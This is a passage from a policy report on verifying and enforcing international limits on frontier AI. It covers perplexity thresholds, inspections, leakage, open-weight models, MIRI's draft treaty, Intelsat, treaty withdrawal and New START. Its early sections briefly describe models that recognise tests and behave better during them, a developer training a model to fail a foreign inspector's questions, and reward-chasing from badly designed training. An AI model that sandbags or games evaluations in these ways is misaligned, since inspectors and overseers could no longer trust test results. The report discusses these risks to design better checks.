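On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a specific goal in monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November. They said the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that a common standard would let developers be cautious without falling behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to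 preserve human control* (2026).

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model only after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for completing tasks such as writing code, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity score.

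Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, IT之家 reports. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, scoring 0.904 and 0.902 (lower is better), but o3 got 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index and GPT-4o got 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, at 0.876, and got 137 on the index. A limit of 0.88 on the text prediction score would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

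Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the score once a limit depended on it. They might shift effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine checks including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

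Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure doesn't account for later training and is hard to compare between companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same two objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but still considers the measure useful. He also quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers it to computing power alone because so much progress comes from efficiency.

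Comparing scores between countries would be harder still. Suppose two equally good models each have a total prediction error of 20 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their scores, measured as error per token, are 1.0 and 0.8. Measuring error per character would solve that problem. But OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so no Chinese laboratory could repeat the measurement. A government could also submit a weaker model than the one it had trained.

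Tests measure more directly the abilities that governments fear, such as helping with a cyberattack. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score does not prove that it lacks one. Models are increasingly able to detect tests, a trend Pachocki expects to continue, and they may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Kaplan noted the same problem when he presented data suggesting that Anthropic's larger models were better behaved.

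A government could deliberately cheat an inspection by having a model behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A developer could likewise train a model to fail questions that looked like they came from a foreign inspector. Secure hardware could prove that the model being tested is the one in use, but not that it behaves the same way outside the test.

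Computing power is easier for rival states to check than the other measures, because chips need electricity and cooling, and some of the evidence is visible from outside. Checking a perplexity score or a test result for an unreleased model requires access to the model itself, which is what a developer most wants to protect. An agreement could use computing power to decide which sites and models to examine, and then base any restrictions on several tests.

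### Who would do the checking?

Each government will keep using its own intelligence services to monitor the others, whatever an agreement says. Aarne and Petrie expect these services to search for violations and report what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons programmes. Each side would trust the evidence from its own services but would not have to accept the other side's.

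Joint inspection is better at settling disputes. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a common agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* likewise describes a technical body with staff from some of the member states. A joint American and Chinese team would need experts who understand frontier AI, and their employers might fear what they would tell colleagues at home after a visit.

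When the great powers cannot check each other, a third state with technical skills and ties to both could do the inspecting. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that trust depends on institutions that certify and audit advanced models, because nobody can fully explain how the models work. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India as possible inspectors.

South Korea, India and Singapore each have their own interests. South Korea is an American ally whose companies make memory for AI chips, and India has a disputed border with China. Singapore may be the best placed of the three because it has testing experience and good relations with Beijing, but it depends on American chips. Chinese officials could reasonably ask how Singapore would respond if Washington threatened that supply.

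Letting each side choose some of the inspectors does not necessarily help. After the Korean War, officials from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were assigned to check that neither side brought in more weapons. South Korea accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying, and the American-led UN Command ended the inspections in the South in 1956. A third state would do better with a narrow technical task, such as running the secure facility where both sides compare hashes with the original data. If its staff could not see either side's secrets, the rivals would have less reason to worry about which side it favored.

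### What could rivals promise now?

The United States and China could already check whether the other is keeping some modest promises. Checking compliance with the training limits in many proposals would require access that neither government has offered.

| Promise | Check available in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Announce new data centres above 100 MW | Satellites and building permits | Sites underground or under water |
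| Exchange lists of large sites and their chip numbers | Satellites, sales records and, if both agree, visits | Smuggled chips and sites below 10 MW |
| Test models before release and publish the results | The other side can repeat tests on models it can use or download | Unreleased models, and models that recognise tests |
| Report serious AI incidents | Evidence on the victim's own networks | Incidents that stay inside a laboratory |
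| Keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | None | Software inside secret military systems |
| Keep training runs below a fixed limit | Only partial, unless inspectors can install equipment | Hidden, scattered or more efficient runs |

A promise to announce data centres of 100 megawatts or more would be the easiest to verify, since satellites become reliable at a tenth of that size. It would be a confidence-building measure that limits nobody, although the 45-megawatt run in the example would not need to be announced. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The two governments could add a similar promise for AI, which would rule out large data centres in mines or under the sea.

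A pause in frontier development would need much faster and more intrusive checks, and in Gan's model the amount of monitoring needed grows as chips accumulate. The two countries could prepare for a pause without agreeing to one. Each could set aside an older data centre that holds no valuable models, install the meters and network recorders there, and let the other side's engineers try to cheat. Both would learn how the equipment works on thousands of real chips, which the simulations and single-chip tests cannot show.

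## What happens when states stay outside a partial agreement, or leave it?

States outside an agreement can undo it by taking over the work that members have given up, and inspectors in American and Chinese data centres would not see a training run in a third country. Economists call this shift of work leakage. If members cancel training runs that would have used 100 units of computing power and outsiders start new ones that use 40, the leakage rate is 40%.

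The ten-state example used to explain coalition theory has no leakage, because its outsiders show the same restraint whatever the members do. A climate agreement with 40% leakage would still keep most of its benefit. An AI agreement might lose nearly all of its benefit, because a single dangerous model trained outside the member states could cause the harm that members had limited their own models to prevent.

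### How outsiders can undo a deal

A state outside the agreement can host data centres for companies that want to avoid the members' rules. The companies can use these without moving their staff, as ByteDance did when it rented chips in Malaysia. A member government could also run a secret project in an outside state's data centres. MIRI, which has drafted the fullest proposal for an AI agreement, warns that such collaboration would undermine trust among members.

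Researchers can also move to another country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But they cite David Luan of Amazon, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A country that hired 15 of those people would have more than a tenth of the group.

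Companies in states outside the agreement can sell AI services more cheaply because they do not pay for the members' safety checks and monitoring. This gives companies in member states a reason to lobby their governments to leave. Companies in outside states have a reason to lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits from a more powerful model but bear only a small part of the damage if it caused a catastrophe.

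Members must also monitor each outsider, and this burden is heaviest when the coalition is small. If 25 states matter and five have joined, each member has four outsiders to monitor. Once 20 have joined, four members can share the work of monitoring each outsider. MIRI expects this burden to make small countries hesitate, because they have modest budgets and little intelligence capacity.

Research outside the coalition can gradually make its chip controls ineffective, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model. If the sixfold yearly cut continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² after about two and a half years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same reduction would take about four years. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete 10²² operations in roughly a week.

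### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models spread abilities to outsiders without any of this effort. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far they trail closed models by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as well and counting the days since its release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when it came out. The figure grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

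Other general estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two estimates use different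 tests, so they do not show that the lag has grown since.

A coalition that restricted access to its best closed models would therefore gain a few months. Software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. But users also have to install the fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

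The coalition's effect on open-weight models depends heavily on whether China joins. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. An American-led coalition without China would leave the Chinese developers free to continue, and they would probably catch up within months if the coalition's own companies paused. An agreement that included China could stop their new releases, but neither government could recall the copies that people already have.

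Controlling chips would still limit what outsiders can do with a downloaded model. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, is 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 or more processors. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. So outsiders with few chips are further behind than the headline figures suggest.

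### MIRI's draft agreement

In their draft, Scher and colleagues try to close all these routes at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

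Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. A cluster just under the limit would need about two years at full speed to complete 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is too little to hold Kimi K3 in its released form, so the limit would also cover any cluster that could hold it.

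The table shows how the coalition would treat a state in each position.

| Position | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Member | Access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work; technical aid and shared costs for poorer states |
| Outsider | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment; import bans on its AI services; possible sanctions |
| Leaving member | 12 months' notice, during which it gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
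| Any state trying to build superintelligence | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military action against hardware |

The benefits and penalties follow coalition theory, under which an agreement should make states better off inside it than outside. They would work only if members refused to make exceptions. An AI waiver like the one India received for nuclear trade would give an outsider the main benefit of joining without the obligations.

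Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A professor who taught banned training methods at a university in an outside country could face arrest at home. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. Governments have competed for technical experts before. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with knowledge of weapons and other advanced technology.

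The last step, called "protective actions", includes cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. A member could take such action against another member or an outsider if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would publish its reasons, name its targets and commit to stopping once the danger had passed. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

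Enforcement would be weakest against the coalition's two leaders, the United States and China. Their council governs by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, ultimately, on threats.

### The case against the draft

The agreement cannot begin without both powers, and neither wants it. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate them. Until then, they suggest smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 is close to a hotline, but their agreement to warn each other does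 not suggest that they would accept a halt.

MIRI has also compared the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear threat than an invading army. This seriously weakens the comparison, because those alliances formed after an attack had begun, whereas the agreement would have to stop superintelligence before anyone built it.

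Critics can also object that the agreement might start the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could lead to a much larger war, and governments could misread the evidence that a site is dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that states can already carry out such attacks, and that including them in the agreement would strengthen deterrence and allow limits on their use. They cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. But after the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders knew less about what remained of its programme.

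The law is another obstacle. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a danger that is still years away. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty also cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. An outsider would therefore have no obligation to accept a strike, even if every member had agreed to regard it as lawful.

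Weaker states may see MIRI's proposed coalition as a cartel. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, and a country that left would lose its large chip clusters. The council, made up of only the United States and China, could amend the agreement for every member, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies and that a small council can react quickly. Other countries could propose amendments and might gain seats on the council, whose members would pay the regular budget. The strongest answer to the charge that the arrangement is a cartel is that its training limits would also make the United States and China stop their own frontier work, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

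Taiwan could take part in an agreement without signing it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a state.

### Could middle powers begin without them?

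Some proposals start with middle powers, states that have useful technology or large markets but do not lead in frontier AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes a coalition that could start without the superpowers' cooperation and would use economic pressure to bring them in later.

Middle powers have some leverage over AI chips. MIRI notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan jointly withheld equipment, memory and other parts, they could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and China.

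They could not do much about the chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. The United States could also retaliate. Japan and South Korea depend on it for defence, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users. Coalition theory also predicts that the first members would bear the harm from a confrontation, while countries that waited would share the benefit.

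Market access would be a safer starting point. The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever their developers trained them. Middle powers could jointly require outside testing before a model went on sale in any of their countries. Developers that refused would lose many customers. But developers could still use untested models internally, so the rule would miss dangers that arise before release.

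Middle powers could also pool money, chips and researchers to build their own models. This would make them less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, but it would add another competitor to the race unless they agreed to limits on the project from the start.

### How Intelsat grew

A joint project can attract members by offering them something useful. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but it chose to share one with other countries, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in the developing world. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the resulting organisation, Intelsat, worked.

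The United States negotiated with a small group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks and that developing countries would want equal votes. The group signed interim agreements creating Intelsat in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969.

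Votes were allocated by expected use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1%. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the rules kept the American share above half. The United States could not settle important matters alone, because these needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

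Members invested in the system and paid to use it. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. Members' companies could win contracts if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology.

The United States also promised to renegotiate Intelsat's terms later, and countries accepted American control at first partly because they expected it to shrink. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and required the American company that ran the system to hand over management. By then Intelsat had about 80 members.

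The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. The United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated where they needed to, agreeing that same year to add two satellite links to their hotline, one through Intelsat and one through a Soviet system. China joined Intelsat in 1977, and the Soviet Union joined in 1991, the year it dissolved. A partial agreement can therefore outlast a rivalry and admit a former outsider, though the Soviet Union joined 27 years after Intelsat was founded.

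Intelsat is a weaker precedent for an agreement to limit AI. A telephone network becomes more useful as more countries join, so each new member benefited both itself and the others, whereas a limit on frontier models encourages free riding. Members could share computing clusters as Intelsat's members shared satellites, but outsiders can download an AI model about three months behind the best, a kind of substitute that no European government had in 1964.

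Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for building advanced AI together, not for halting it. It would give a few founding countries full access to the technology and later members less access. It acknowledges that leaving out China would make negotiations easier but could increase the risk of a race or even a war.

### The right to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, searched treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer for rules on how they end. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most covered a single state that wants to leave early.

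The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all parties consent. When a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice.

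Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances, which must affect something essential to the parties' original consent and radically transform their remaining duties. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI could be such a change. But the article also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and governments that had written rules about outsiders could hardly claim that. A specific exit clause would be safer than relying on Article 62.

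Many arms treaties let a state leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, so the notice period matters a great deal. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its decision one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the decision and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. Governments still disagree about whether it left legally.

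Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Four months is short compared with other agreements, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 treaties studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

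Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up its large chip clusters. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's chips. Their rule protects the states that stay, whereas Finke's four-month notice period protects a state that fears falling behind. A government that doubts the agreement will last is more likely to sign on Finke's terms, but if it left, its rivals would have only those four months to respond. If a new data centre takes four months to build, the departing state could have one ready when its obligations ended.

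Finke would also give the agreement a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would set the conditions for members to relax the limits. This avoids having to define safe AI in advance. But a known end date lets companies prepare to race as soon as the limits end, and it leaves no limits if governments fail to agree on what comes next.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments had extended it by five years, the longest extension it permitted, so they knew five years ahead when it would end, but they had no replacement when it did.

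Most of the checks on compliance with New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. It also stopped the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Missile silos and submarines can still be counted by satellite, but the number of warheads on each missile cannot.

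President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept and said he wanted a better treaty that included China. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 1991, by contrast, the Soviet Union and the United States withdrew thousands of tactical weapons based on informal promises.

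China was outside the treaty but made its renewal harder. Its arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control was now impossible without China. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 warheads. A freeze would leave China far behind, while an equal limit near the American level would let it expand its arsenal to about eight times its current size. Russia wanted any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

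An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country began to catch up. Each might then refuse to renew unless the newcomer joined, and the newcomer would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it behind.

On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had been suspended since 2021. The next day, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for arms talks as soon as possible. The talks had still not begun in late September, when Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). After the Shenzhen summit in November produced only a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, Putin said the leaders' declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to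 comply, according to The Korea Times.
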